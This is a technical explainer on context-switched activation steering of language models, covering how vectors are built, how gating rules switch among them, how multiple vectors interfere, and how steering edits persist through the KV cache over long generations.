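# Stability of context-switched activation steering during long generations

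## How a language model is steered while it writes

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording its prompt. While the model runs, a few lines of code add a fixed vector to its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every piece of text. This shifts the output towards some behaviour, such as more caution or a warmer tone. Context-switched steering keeps several vectors, one for each kind of text or behaviour, and changes which one is active, and how strongly, as the model writes.

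Most published tests use one vector and one short answer. A long conversation with several vectors is harder to predict, because the model uses the results of every earlier edit to compute the rest of the text. The steering might swing back and forth, lose its effect, or gradually degrade the text. How these failures could happen depends on how the model produces text.

### Tokens, layers and the cache

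A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats this on the longer text. The model's own output is part of its input from the second token it writes onward.

The computation runs through a stack of layers (Llama-3.3-70B has 80). Each token enters as a vector that represents that token alone. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and after the last layer the model turns the total into next-token probabilities. This running total is called the *residual stream*, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In large models it can hold tens of thousands of numbers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added at a middle layer can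 still change the output.

Each token has a residual stream of its own, and attention is the part of the network that moves information from one token's stream to another's. For the current token, an attention head computes a query vector q. For every token that it can draw on, it has a key vector k and a value vector. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, lightly simplified, the head then takes a weighted average:

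weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σ (weight of j × value of j) / Σ (weight of j)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. An earlier token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value determines what the token contributes.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change once the model has computed them, so it stores them in the *KV cache*. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and writes a key and a value for each token at every layer. In decode, it produces one token per step, and each step reads the entire cache and appends one new entry per layer.

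Once a steering vector has changed a token's residual stream at some layer, the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the changed stream, and the cache stores them. Switching the vector off stops new edits but leaves these cached keys and values as they are.

### Building a vector and adding it

The usual recipe needs two sets of examples, one that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite or its absence. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the residual stream at a chosen layer, average each set and subtract. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the result as v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages. This v is the *steering vector*. During generation the extra code replaces the residual stream h at that layer by

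h' = h + αv

and the number α is the *strength*.

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers instead of thousands. Two cautious medical answers give (3, 1, 2) and (5, 3, 2), with mean (4, 2, 2). Two careless ones give (1, 0, 1) and (3, 2, −1), with mean (2, 1, 0). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (2, 1, 2), and its length is 3. While the model is writing, its residual stream at some token is h = (1, 4, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 adds half of v to h, which gives (2, 4.5, 1). The *alignment score* is the projection of the stream onto the steering direction, computed as the dot product with v divided by the length of v. Steering raises it from 2 to 3.5.

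With α = 4, the same token becomes (9, 8, 8), with an alignment score of 14. But the added vector is 12 long and the original stream only about 4, so the sum points within 15 degrees of v, whereas the original pointed about 60 degrees away. Any other token of ordinary size would end up pointing in nearly the same direction, so the added vector obscures most of what set this token apart from its neighbours.

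Researchers subtracted activations before they began averaging the differences. Activation Addition, presented in its latest form in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), uses the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Adding this vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because…" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector from one pair is noisy, however. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Each pair gave the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter for the behaviour and once with the letter for its opposite. Because the two prompts differ only in that letter, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out.

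It cancels only if the two sets match in everything else. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics, and the steering score of a plain mean-based vector fell by 46%. The vector had come to point mostly at the topic. It also matters where in the text the activations are taken from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied this choice and kept every later step the same. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average across three models, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers that display the behaviour.

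Papers define the steering strength α differently, so their values are not comparable. Xenos and colleagues set α as a fraction of each token's activation size, because that size varies a great deal between layers and models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), α = 1 moves a token's activation by the average distance between the good and the bad examples. A strength of 4 is an ordinary setting on this second scale but far above the first scale's maximum of 1.

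### Which tokens receive the vector

The code can edit activations at the prompt tokens, the output tokens, or both. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that methods commonly steer a single position, such as the last input token, or apply the same strength at every position they steer. Activation Addition edits a few positions in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every position after the prompt, and Ye and colleagues also leave the prompt unedited.

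Steering has a much larger effect when it is applied to the prompt as well as the output. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to conceal its failures, then steered it towards honesty at a fixed strength. On a scale of 0 to 100, honesty was 24 without steering, 38 when they steered only the output and 75 when they steered the prompt too. For compassion, against a prompt that called for dismissive answers, the figures were 25, 62 and 78. Steering both reduced *coherence*, the fluency and structure of the text as scored by another model. For compassion, coherence was 87, compared with 93 for output-only steering. Output-only steering probably has less effect because it leaves the hostile instructions in the cache as the model first encoded them.

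Steering only a few tokens can also be enough. Zhu and Zhu steered only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to the model's general ability. In one case, steering a single prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue refusing without further steering. The influence persists after steering stops, through either the cache or the text already generated.

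In a conversation, the model's first reply becomes part of the prompt for the second. If the two replies are steered with different vectors, the model writes the second while attending to cache entries that were computed under the first vector.

### An assistant with three vectors

An assistant might have three steering vectors. The first is for medical caution and comes from contrasting answers that name risks and send people to a doctor or pharmacist with answers that simply give advice. The second is for emotional support. A close counterpart is the compassion vector of Herbster and colleagues, who used 50 emotionally difficult messages, each with compassionate and dismissive replies. They fitted a classifier instead of subtracting means, but the two methods gave almost the same direction. The third is for plain technical style and comes from contrasting terse answers that contain commands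 and code with chatty ones.

A user asks this assistant why a script that reminds her father to take his blood thinner sends every reminder twice, so the technical vector is active. Two messages later, she writes that he has taken two doses this morning, and medical caution should quickly take over. Once he is safe, she writes that the bug was hers and that she cannot stop thinking about it, which calls for emotional support. Then she wants to fix the script, and the conversation keeps switching among the three for an hour.

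A *mode* specifies which steering vector is active and the rule that sets its strength. A *switching rule* chooses the mode for each message or even each token. The switching rule may be anything from a keyword list to a classifier that monitors the model's activations.

### Oscillation, drift and compounding

*Oscillation* means repeated swings in the alignment score or the mode, caused by steering that reacts to its own effect. Suppose a rule switches the emotional support vector on when the assistant's text sounds cold and off when it sounds warm. The vector warms the text, so the rule switches it off. The text then cools, and the rule switches the vector on again. As this repeats, the daughter gets a reply that alternates between warm passages and bullet points.

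*Drift* is a slow one-way change in the steering's effect, or in what a fixed direction represents. The support vector that produced a kind reply in the third message might have a barely noticeable effect in the thirtieth, at the same strength. After an hour of talk about the script, the medical caution vector might start producing warnings about untested code.

*Compounding* means that damage per token grows with the number of earlier edited tokens, beyond what length alone causes. For example, the assistant writes a 4,000-token walkthrough of the repaired script while steered with the technical vector. The first page is clean, the second repeats a heading, and by the fourth the same command appears every few lines. An unsteered walkthrough of the same length stays readable.

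Simple over-steering is a different, more familiar fault. The strength is too high from the first token, so the first sentence is already bad. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers lowered the quality of single answers, as judged by both human readers and the model that scored them, so they kept the multipliers small. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a reason in a simplified model of a transformer. As the strength α grows, the probability of most tokens that fit the target concept rises, peaks and then falls, until only a few tokens share nearly all of the probability. They call the intermediate range of α a "sweet spot".

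However, those peaks fall at different strengths in different contexts, so a strength that suits the question about the script may be too high for the message about guilt. A bad thirtieth reply therefore does not by itself show that the earlier conversation caused the problem. This can be tested by sending the thirtieth request in a fresh conversation at the same strength. If the reply is just as bad, the earlier conversation was not the cause.

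### Why length matters

Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on multiple-choice questions and single open-ended answers, using Llama 2, whose context window (the most text it can take in at once) was about 4,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens, according to Li and colleagues, and recent commercial systems can take in more. The method for choosing α has changed much less. Researchers try a range of strengths on short answers, pick the best one that keeps the text fluent, and use it from then on.

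Xenos and colleagues chose their steering settings on the first reply of a conversation, with a cap of 300 tokens, and kept them for 20 turns on Qwen3-8B. With the ordinary mean-difference vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 36% to 10%. Almost all of the loss was in fluency, which fell from 65% to 13%, while the share of replies on the concept barely changed. Unsteered replies stayed fluent to the end. If a third of the early replies already read badly, the strength was too high for some concepts from the start, and the later damage came on top of that. With their own vector, which filters out variation that the target shares with other concepts, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell only from 93% to 80%. The test covered only 30 conversations per method, on five concepts, but the gap between the two vectors is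 too large for the small sample to explain.

Steering can also fade while the text stays readable. *DIAL* (2026) steers every token with a method trained only on single-turn responses. The method's concept score dropped from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth. Over those turns, it scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone, so harder requests cannot explain the lower scores.

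Other long runs remain stable. *VERS* (2026) adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in one long answer to reduce expressions of doubt. It removed 99–100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, and repetition decreased over the course of the answer. The run may have remained stable because such sparse edits don't directly change most of the cache, but the experiment did not compare them with denser edits.

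Length also degrades the text, even without steering. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a model continues its own text at great length, with the aim of matching the rise and fall of the storm in Joseph Conrad's novel. A judge model marked 65% of the passages as degenerate under constant steering and 50% without steering, so most of the breakdown under constant steering would probably have happened anyway.

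## Rules that choose which vector is active

In the conversation about the father's blood thinner, the switching rule has to select the technical vector first, then medical caution, then emotional support. Number the modes: 0 for no steering, 1 for medical caution, 2 for emotional support and 3 for technical style. The switching rule is then a function σ(t) that gives the number of the mode at token t, and the steering edit becomes

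h'ₜ = hₜ + αₖvₖ, with k = σ(t)

A *gate* is the special case in which σ takes only the values 0 and 1.

Each vector needs its own strength, so αₖ has a subscript. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at many strengths. Most behaviours faded once the strength passed a low or moderate value, but a few formatting habits benefited from higher strengths. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector worked (correlation −0.05), so there is no obvious way to choose a strength without testing it.

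Switching rules differ in when they choose and what they base the choice on. In general,

σ(t) = R(zₜ, σ(t−1))

where zₜ is whatever the rule reads at token t, and σ(t−1) is the previous mode. Three questions separate one rule from another: how often it recomputes σ, what zₜ contains, and whether the previous mode has any influence.

A rule may recompute σ once per prompt, once per turn, at paragraph breaks or at every token. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) describes a router that picks a steering direction for each request to a model working on computer security challenges. Over 28 runs, the router changed direction at 65 of 964 opportunities, a little over twice per run. A rule that recomputes σ at every token has thousands of opportunities to switch in one long answer. Most token-level gates compute each value without memory of earlier ones. Adding memory can delay a switch back,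 which matters when the gate reacts to the effects of its own steering.

### Conditional Activation Steering

A refusal vector applied to every prompt makes a model refuse nearly everything. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added one to Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model. Refusals rose from 19% to 98% on harmful prompts and from 1% to 92% on harmless ones. To prevent this, they developed Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which uses one vector to detect the prompts that call for steering and another to steer.

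The first is the *condition vector* c. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 harm categories, and matched each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the residual stream over each prompt's tokens, subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component, the direction along which the centred examples vary most. The second is the *behaviour vector* v, an ordinary steering vector. They extracted it in the same way from 10,000 pairs of answers, one opening with a refusal and the other with compliance, but averaged over only the tokens of the opening.

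When a prompt arrives, the method projects the residual stream h onto c and computes the cosine between h and this projection. The algebra simplifies to

similarity = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

which is the cosine between h and c without its sign. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first squash the projection with a tanh function, which changes the values somewhat.) The gate then compares the similarity with a threshold θ. For each model, they searched over layers, thresholds and both directions of comparison for the combination that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts.

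In Hermes 2 Pro, the best gate was at layer 7 and turned steering on when the similarity was below 0.048. Harmful prompts resembled the condition vector less than harmless ones did. Only the search can determine which side of the threshold harmful prompts fall on, because a principal component has no natural sign and the similarity discards the sign anyway.

If the prompt meets the condition, the code adds the behaviour vector at higher layers (15 and 17 to 24 in Hermes 2 Pro). With this gate, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones. Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 91% and 2.2%, compared with 100% and 96% when the vector was always on. The gate removed almost all unwanted refusals, but it also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by about 15 percentage points in Hermes 2 Pro and 9 in Qwen.

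CAST checks its condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and keeps the result for the whole reply, so the mode can change only between replies.

### Gates that decide again at every token

Later methods often make this decision for each token instead of once per prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1. A small classifier at each steered layer estimates how much the current token's activation resembles undesired text, and this estimate scales the edit.

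Both methods still add the whole vector whenever they steer. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) instead gates each coordinate of the residual stream separately, using two tests. The first, computed once in advance, discards coordinates that carry little information about the target. For each coordinate, it estimates the probability that a random undesired example has a higher value than a random desired one. A probability of 0.5 means the coordinate carries no information, and with 700 examples of each kind, the test keeps only coordinates with a probability below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The second test runs at every token. It compares the coordinate's current value with two bell curves, one fitted to its values in undesired examples and the other to its values in desired examples, and steers the coordinate only if the current value is more probable under the undesired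 curve.

In the earlier example, v = (2, 1, 2), the cautious answers averaged (4, 2, 2), and the careless ones averaged (2, 1, 0). If both groups have the same spread, the more probable group is the one with the nearer mean. At a token with h = (1, 4, 0), the first and third numbers are nearer to the careless means, and the second is nearer to the cautious one. With α = 0.5, the second test therefore adds half of (2, 0, 2), leaving the second number unchanged. The alignment score rises from 2 to 3.33, compared with 3.5 for the full vector.

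Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity while keeping fluency within 5% of the unsteered model's and the score on a broad knowledge test within 3%.

| Toxic continuations | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST, checked at every token | 3.70% | 3.56% |
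| The same with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| The same with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The "CAST" in this comparison uses the same arithmetic as the original but, unlike the original, checks the condition again at every generated token. The graded gate of DSAS is slightly ahead of the yes-or-no gate on one model and behind it on the other, so it is not clearly better. The coordinate gates help in all four comparisons. They also help stop the model from mentioning a concept such as football, though less on Qwen, where adding them to CAST cut mentions from 67% to 61% of the unsteered rate.

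Most of the gain comes from the test that runs at every token, which on its own beat the fixed test in seven of eight settings. This test also makes the switching far more complicated, because each combination of open and closed coordinates produces a different vector. A residual stream with D coordinates therefore has up to 2ᴰ modes, all made from pieces of one original vector.

### Several vectors, each with its own gate

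An assistant with three vectors needs more than a single gate. In 2024, *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) already kept one vector per category of harm, retrieved the relevant one and added it at every token position. The alternative is to keep all the vectors available and give each a gate. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, did this with a method called MAT-Steer:

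h' = h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + G₃(h)v₃

Each gate Gₖ is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the token's activation. Training adjusts the vectors and gates together to move the activations of bad examples towards those of good ones. It penalises gates that open on good examples or on too many tokens, and vectors that point in similar directions. The method rescales each edited activation to its original length.

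On Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, accuracy on a truthfulness test rose from 49.9% to 61.9%, compared with 58.6% for the best competing steering method. The gates were also selective. On toxic sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14, while on neutral sentences the toxicity gate averaged 0.08. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the penalty on similar vectors, truthfulness fell by 2.3 points. Removing the penalty for editing good examples lowered it by 4.6 points, so leaving good tokens alone mattered more than keeping the vectors distinct.

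MAT-Steer edits only the tokens of the user's query, whereas *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) edits every output token in every layer. Each attribute has a gate that opens only when the token's alignment score for that attribute is negative, and opens wider the more negative the score is. ORBIT combines the attributes whose gates are open into one target direction and rotates the activation towards it, without changing the activation's length or anything unrelated to the attributes.

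Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with simply adding the vectors, using a measure that is positive only if every targeted attribute improves. On Llama-3.2-3B with personality traits such as humour and empathy, simple addition scored 2.30 with one trait, 0.49 with two and 0.11 with three. ORBIT scored 4.36, 2.32 and 0.99, so it still lost most of its advantage over the unsteered model as the number of traits grew. They tested only single-turn conversations.

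### Outside signals and feedback loops

A rule that depends only on the user's text is an outside signal. The daughter's message determines σ for the entire reply before the model starts writing, so steering the reply cannot change σ. The steering may still go wrong, but only because the vectors, their strengths or the timing of the switches are badly chosen.

If a rule reads activations during the reply, its choices can depend on its earlier choices. The activation at token t depends on the text and cache so far, which depend on the earlier edits, which depend on σ(1) to σ(t−1). Through this feedback loop, steering can cause switching even if the user's request never changes.

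Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe such a loop in their method. They fit their gates to unsteered activations, but in use the gate at each layer receives activations that steering at lower layers has already changed. If that steering has pushed a token away from toxic text, the higher gates open less. The feedback is more direct when a rule depends on the same quantity that steering changes. Herbster and colleagues tested rules that compare each token's alignment score with a boundary and edit only the tokens below it. If the effect of one edit carries over to the next token, it therefore makes the next edit smaller or prevents it.

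| Method | Recomputes σ | Reads | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Lee and colleagues | once per prompt | the prompt's activations | holds the result for the reply |
| CAST, Fereidouni and colleagues | at every output token | the current activation | none |
| DSAS, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues | at every token and steered layer | activations that lower layers may have steered | none |
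| MAT-Steer, Nguyen and colleagues | at every query token | the query's activations | none |
| ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues | at every output token and layer | alignment scores | none |
| Boundary rules, Herbster and colleagues | at every steered token | the alignment score | none |

The gate's position in the network also affects how past steering can influence it. If the code edits only one layer and the gate reads that layer just before the edit, everything that feeds into the reading, including the cached keys and values of earlier tokens, comes from layers below the edit. Past steering can then reach the gate only through the words it led the model to write. Fereidouni and colleagues used this arrangement in their tests. Gates at many layers, as in DSAS and ORBIT, also respond to edits at lower layers of the same token and to edited entries in the cache.

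In a conversation, even an outside signal is only approximately independent of the steering. From the second turn on, a CAST condition computed over the whole prompt depends partly on text generated under steering. A rule that uses only the user's latest message avoids this, but steering can still affect the choice of vector once per turn, through the user's reaction to the previous reply. For example, if a curt answer upsets the daughter, her next message may switch on emotional support.

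### Two categories at once

If the daughter writes, "He's had two doses and it's my fault," her message is both medical and emotional, but σ(t) gives a single number. *ASA* (2026), a method for agents that call software tools, scores every domain and picks the highest, which would leave out either caution or support here. The alternative is to treat the combination as its own mode. Three vectors that can each be on or off give eight modes, including no steering, and σ still has one value per token.

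Lee and colleagues allow such combinations by running several if-then rules at once. They found that the rules can conflict. When one rule suppressed refusals for some categories and another induced them for others, the induced refusals could become weaker.

How much two vectors interfere depends on the angle between them. Let ρ be the cosine of that angle, and let b₁ and b₂ be the lengths of the two pushes (each is the strength times the length of the vector). Adding both changes the alignment scores by

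change in score 1 = b₁ + ρb₂

change in score 2 = ρb₁ + b₂

If the caution and support vectors have a cosine of 0.6, and each push is meant to raise its own score by 3, applying both raises each score by 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8. That is 60% more than intended, and it can exceed the useful range of strengths even if each vector alone stayed within it. Reducing each push to 1.875 raises both scores by the intended 3. If the aim is to raise caution and lower support, pushes of 3 and −3 mostly cancel, and the scores change by only 1.2 and −1.2.

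Overlap between the vectors also affects switching. When the assistant switches from caution to support at the same strength, the direct push on the caution score only falls from 3 to 1.8, because the support vector also raises that score. This is separate from any effect of the earlier steering that remains in the cache.

Cosines of this size do occur. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues measured the cosines between vectors for five traits in Llama 2 7B Chat in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026). They ranged from 0.03, for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, to 0.87, for power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Wealth-seeking and coordination had a cosine of 0.62. Among the conversational tones that Ghasemi and colleagues measured, "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, and "concise" and "expert" had −0.45. A plain technical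 style should probably be both concise and expert, but with a cosine of −0.45, a push of 3 along each vector raises each score by only 1.65.

The equations are exact for the alignment scores at the edited layer, but behaviour does not necessarily change in proportion to those scores. In one test, Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model both less sycophantic and warmer. Without steering, the model preferred the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Subtracting the sycophancy vector alone reduced this to 26.5%, and adding the warmth vector as well raised it only to 30%.

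Their remedy is to describe the residual stream by how much of each vector it contains:

h = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two vectors scaled to length 1, and r is perpendicular to both. The method sets z₁ and z₂ to target values instead of adding fixed amounts. Setting one does not change the other, so the order does not matter. With this method, the model preferred the warm answer 43% of the time in the sycophancy test. Across the five most strongly overlapping pairs of traits, changing the strength of one trait disturbed the other about half as much as before (an average spread of 0.83, compared with 1.51).

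The alignment scores are still not separate, because score 2 equals z₂ + ρz₁. With a cosine of 0.6, raising the amount of caution by 3 raises the support score by 1.8. A gate that turns on the support vector when the support score is low may therefore stay closed because the caution vector has raised that score, even if the reply is not supportive at all.

### When the rule picks the wrong category

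A switching rule can also choose the wrong vector. The router in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* chose the right category for 50.6% of 79 held-out test cases. If the wrong vector has a cosine of ρ with the right one, the target score still gets ρ times the intended push, which is 60% of it at ρ = 0.6, nothing at 0, and a push in the opposite direction at −0.45. A wrong choice therefore loses less of the intended push when the vectors overlap more, although the same overlap causes problems when both are active at once.

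Choosing the wrong domain can cause two errors in *ASA*, because the domain determines both the steering vector and the classifier that predicts whether the request needs a tool. Categories with similar meanings are harder to tell apart. When Lee and colleagues restricted a model to answering one category of request, it refused everything else more reliably if that category was hate speech than if it was legal opinions, which are closer to ordinary requests.

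How long a mistake lasts depends on how often the rule recomputes σ. If a once-per-message rule misclassifies the news about the two doses as another question about the script, the technical vector stays on for the whole reply. A token-level rule can correct the error after a few words, unless the technical vector has already made the reply look like an answer about the script.

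## How an edit at one token reaches later tokens

A badly chosen vector does lasting harm only if something carries its effect from one token to the next. Each token has its own residual stream, so adding the vector at every token of a 4,000-token answer does not build up 4,000 copies in one stream.

With v = (2, 1, 2) and α = 0.5, as before, the edit raises the alignment score of the first output token by 1.5 and that of the 4,000th by the same amount, because the other 3,999 copies of the vector are in other tokens' streams. Copies add up when the code edits several layers, because those edits are added to the same token's stream. Adding this vector at ten layers would raise a token's score by up to 15, but the next token would still start from its own embedding.

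In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary activation steering accumulates across both layers and time steps until small edits become over-steering. Across layers, the edits simply add. They do not measure the accumulation across time steps, which requires some form of memory. Three channels could provide that memory: the edited keys and values in the KV cache, the text the model has already written, and any memory inside the switching rule.

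### Edited keys and values in the cache

The cache can carry a lot of information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on what would count as an individual mind in a language model, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count 64,000 links that Llama 3 70B can draw on when it processes token 101 (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens). Each link carries 128 numbers. Steering a token changes all of its links above the edited layer.

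However, the links do not simply add their contributions. An attention head takes a weighted average, and the weights sum to 1. If steering shifts every cached value by the same vector c, then

output = Σ wⱼ(valueⱼ + c) = Σ wⱼ valueⱼ + c

where wⱼ is the weight of token j. The head's output shifts by one copy of c, whether the cache holds ten tokens or ten thousand. *DISCO* (2025) proves this result along with a counterpart for keys. Adding one vector to every key multiplies all the unnormalised weights by the same factor, which cancels, so attention does not change at all.

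If steering has edited only some of the tokens, the shift is c times the share of attention that goes to the edited ones. With output-only steering, this share is close to zero at the start of a reply, when nearly all the attention goes to the unedited prompt. It tends to rise as the reply adds edited tokens to the cache, but it can't exceed 1. The shift that comes through the cache can therefore grow for a while and then level off.

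Real models depart from this in two ways. Normalisation rescales the edit differently at each token. Many models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so one shift in the residual stream becomes a different shift in every key and no longer cancels. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that coherence fell to 27% when steering edited cached keys and values together, but that editing only the values worked. The failed attempt combined keys from different positions, so it probably overstates the harm from an ordinary steering vector. When Belitsky and colleagues edited the keys of one prompt token, accuracy barely changed as they varied the key strength from 0 to 0.4.

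Keys and values at one layer affect only that layer's output and the layers above. Each time an edit's effect passes through the cache to a later token, it moves up at least one layer, and after the top layer it can change only the next-token probabilities. The cache alone therefore cannot form an endless loop, however long the text. The effect can re-enter at the bottom of the network only by changing a generated token.

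Within those limits, a cached edit continues to affect later tokens. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) relies on this by rescaling some cached values once, while the model reads the prompt, and reusing them for the whole answer. Belitsky and colleagues also made a single edit, using vectors taken from worked solutions to change the cache entries of the last prompt token. The average answer from Llama 3.2 1B grew from 122 to 291 tokens. Much of that growth may have come through the generated text, though, since an answer that opens with "Step 1" tends to continue to step 2 even without the cached edit.

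In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by fixing the text of a conversation's first turn in advance. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept, such as death or programming, while it computed the cache for that turn. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how the cache could carry such information, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Steering with a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

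Without the document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The effect depended heavily on the question. The shift was below 0.2 percentage points on simple factual questions but reached 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong. The cache also held information about which concept had been injected. With the best prompt, the model's prediction read at layer 62 of 64 picked the correct concept from a list of nine 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

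A cached edit can affect a particular answer while barely changing most of the later text. After the assistant switches from the medical caution vector back to the technical one, the old edits might leave the repaired script unchanged but still affect the assistant's answer when the daughter asks whether the script is safe to rely on.

Moving a conversation to another server can erase these edits because, as Beckmann and Butlin note, the cache is usually rebuilt from the transcript. For an unsteered model, the rebuilt cache is nearly identical to the old one. For a steered model, the result depends on what the steering code does during the rebuild. If steering is off, the old edits disappear. If the current mode's vector is applied throughout, the model re-encodes every earlier turn under a vector that may not have been active when that turn was written.

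### The text and the rule's own memory

When steering changes which word the model picks, the new word enters at the bottom layer like any other token. Every later token can attend to it at every layer, even if the steering code never runs again. The word remains in the context even if a server rebuilds the cache.

Through this channel, an edit affects later tokens only if it changes which word the model chooses. Raising a word's probability from 30% to 33% usually leaves the choice unchanged, but when the choice does change, the rest of the paragraph may change with it. *VERS* tested a small Qwen model whose reasoning it steers on maths problems. At ordinary paragraph breaks, 8.8% of the next paragraphs opened with doubt. One weak edit towards doubt, at a single token, raised this to 35.1%, whereas a random vector of the same length gave 6.5%. Once the model has written "Wait, let me double-check",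 those words make a check more likely whether or not steering continues.

The switching rule has memory if its choice depends on anything other than the current reading. CAST keeps one decision about the prompt for the whole reply. Another rule might keep a running average of the alignment score:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current score

Each token's influence on this average halves about every seven tokens. The designer chooses how quickly the average forgets earlier tokens and can reset it at any time, but has no such control over the text.

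### Replaying the same text with the edit on and off

These channels normally operate together. To separate them, a researcher can take a finished steered answer and run it through the model twice, with exactly the same words. In one run the code makes the same edits at the same places as before, and in the other it makes none. At each position, the researcher compares the probability of the word that comes next in the answer:

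ratio = probability with the edits / probability without them

Both runs contain the same words, so the text channel cannot cause a difference between them. The edits follow a recorded schedule, so the switching rule's memory cannot cause one either. Immediately after an edited token, the ratio includes the direct effect of that edit. Everywhere else, only the cache can make the ratio differ from 1.

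*VERS* reports this test on 789 answers to hard maths questions, totalling 1.93 million tokens. The code steered Qwen3-1.7B at every paragraph break with a vector of the same norm as the token's own residual stream, which is a large edit. For words directly after a break, the median ratio was 793, so the edit typically made the chosen word hundreds of times more likely. For all other words, the median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1% of ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and only 30 above 10. The cached edits therefore changed the probability of about 22 tokens by more than 20% in an average answer of about 2,450 tokens.

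A second test in *VERS* checks whether repeated steering wears off. It used 120 questions, mostly grade-school maths, and a closely related vector, again added at every paragraph break. The table gives the share of paragraphs that opened with doubt, grouped by position in the answer.

| Paragraphs | No steering | Steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
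| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Doubt did not return as the steered answers went on, so dozens of earlier edits in the cache did not weaken the later ones. The random vector barely changed the amount of doubt, so the effect came from the steering vector's direction. Paragraph length stayed about the same in all three conditions. Unlike the replay, this test leaves all the channels open.

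Both tests edited few tokens, about 3–5% in the second test and about 1% in the replay. If attention were spread evenly, the averaging formula implies that steering every token could put 20 to 33 times as much of the vector into each head's output as the second test did. The edit also came about 70% of the way up the network, so only the layers above it stored edited keys and values. A vector added at a middle layer would reach more of the cache. These tests therefore cannot rule out the conversation-level damage that researchers have found with denser steering.

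The replay is also limited because it scores one word at a time and then continues with the recorded text. When the model writes freely, any of those 22 shifts per answer could change a word, and the model would then generate later words from the changed text.

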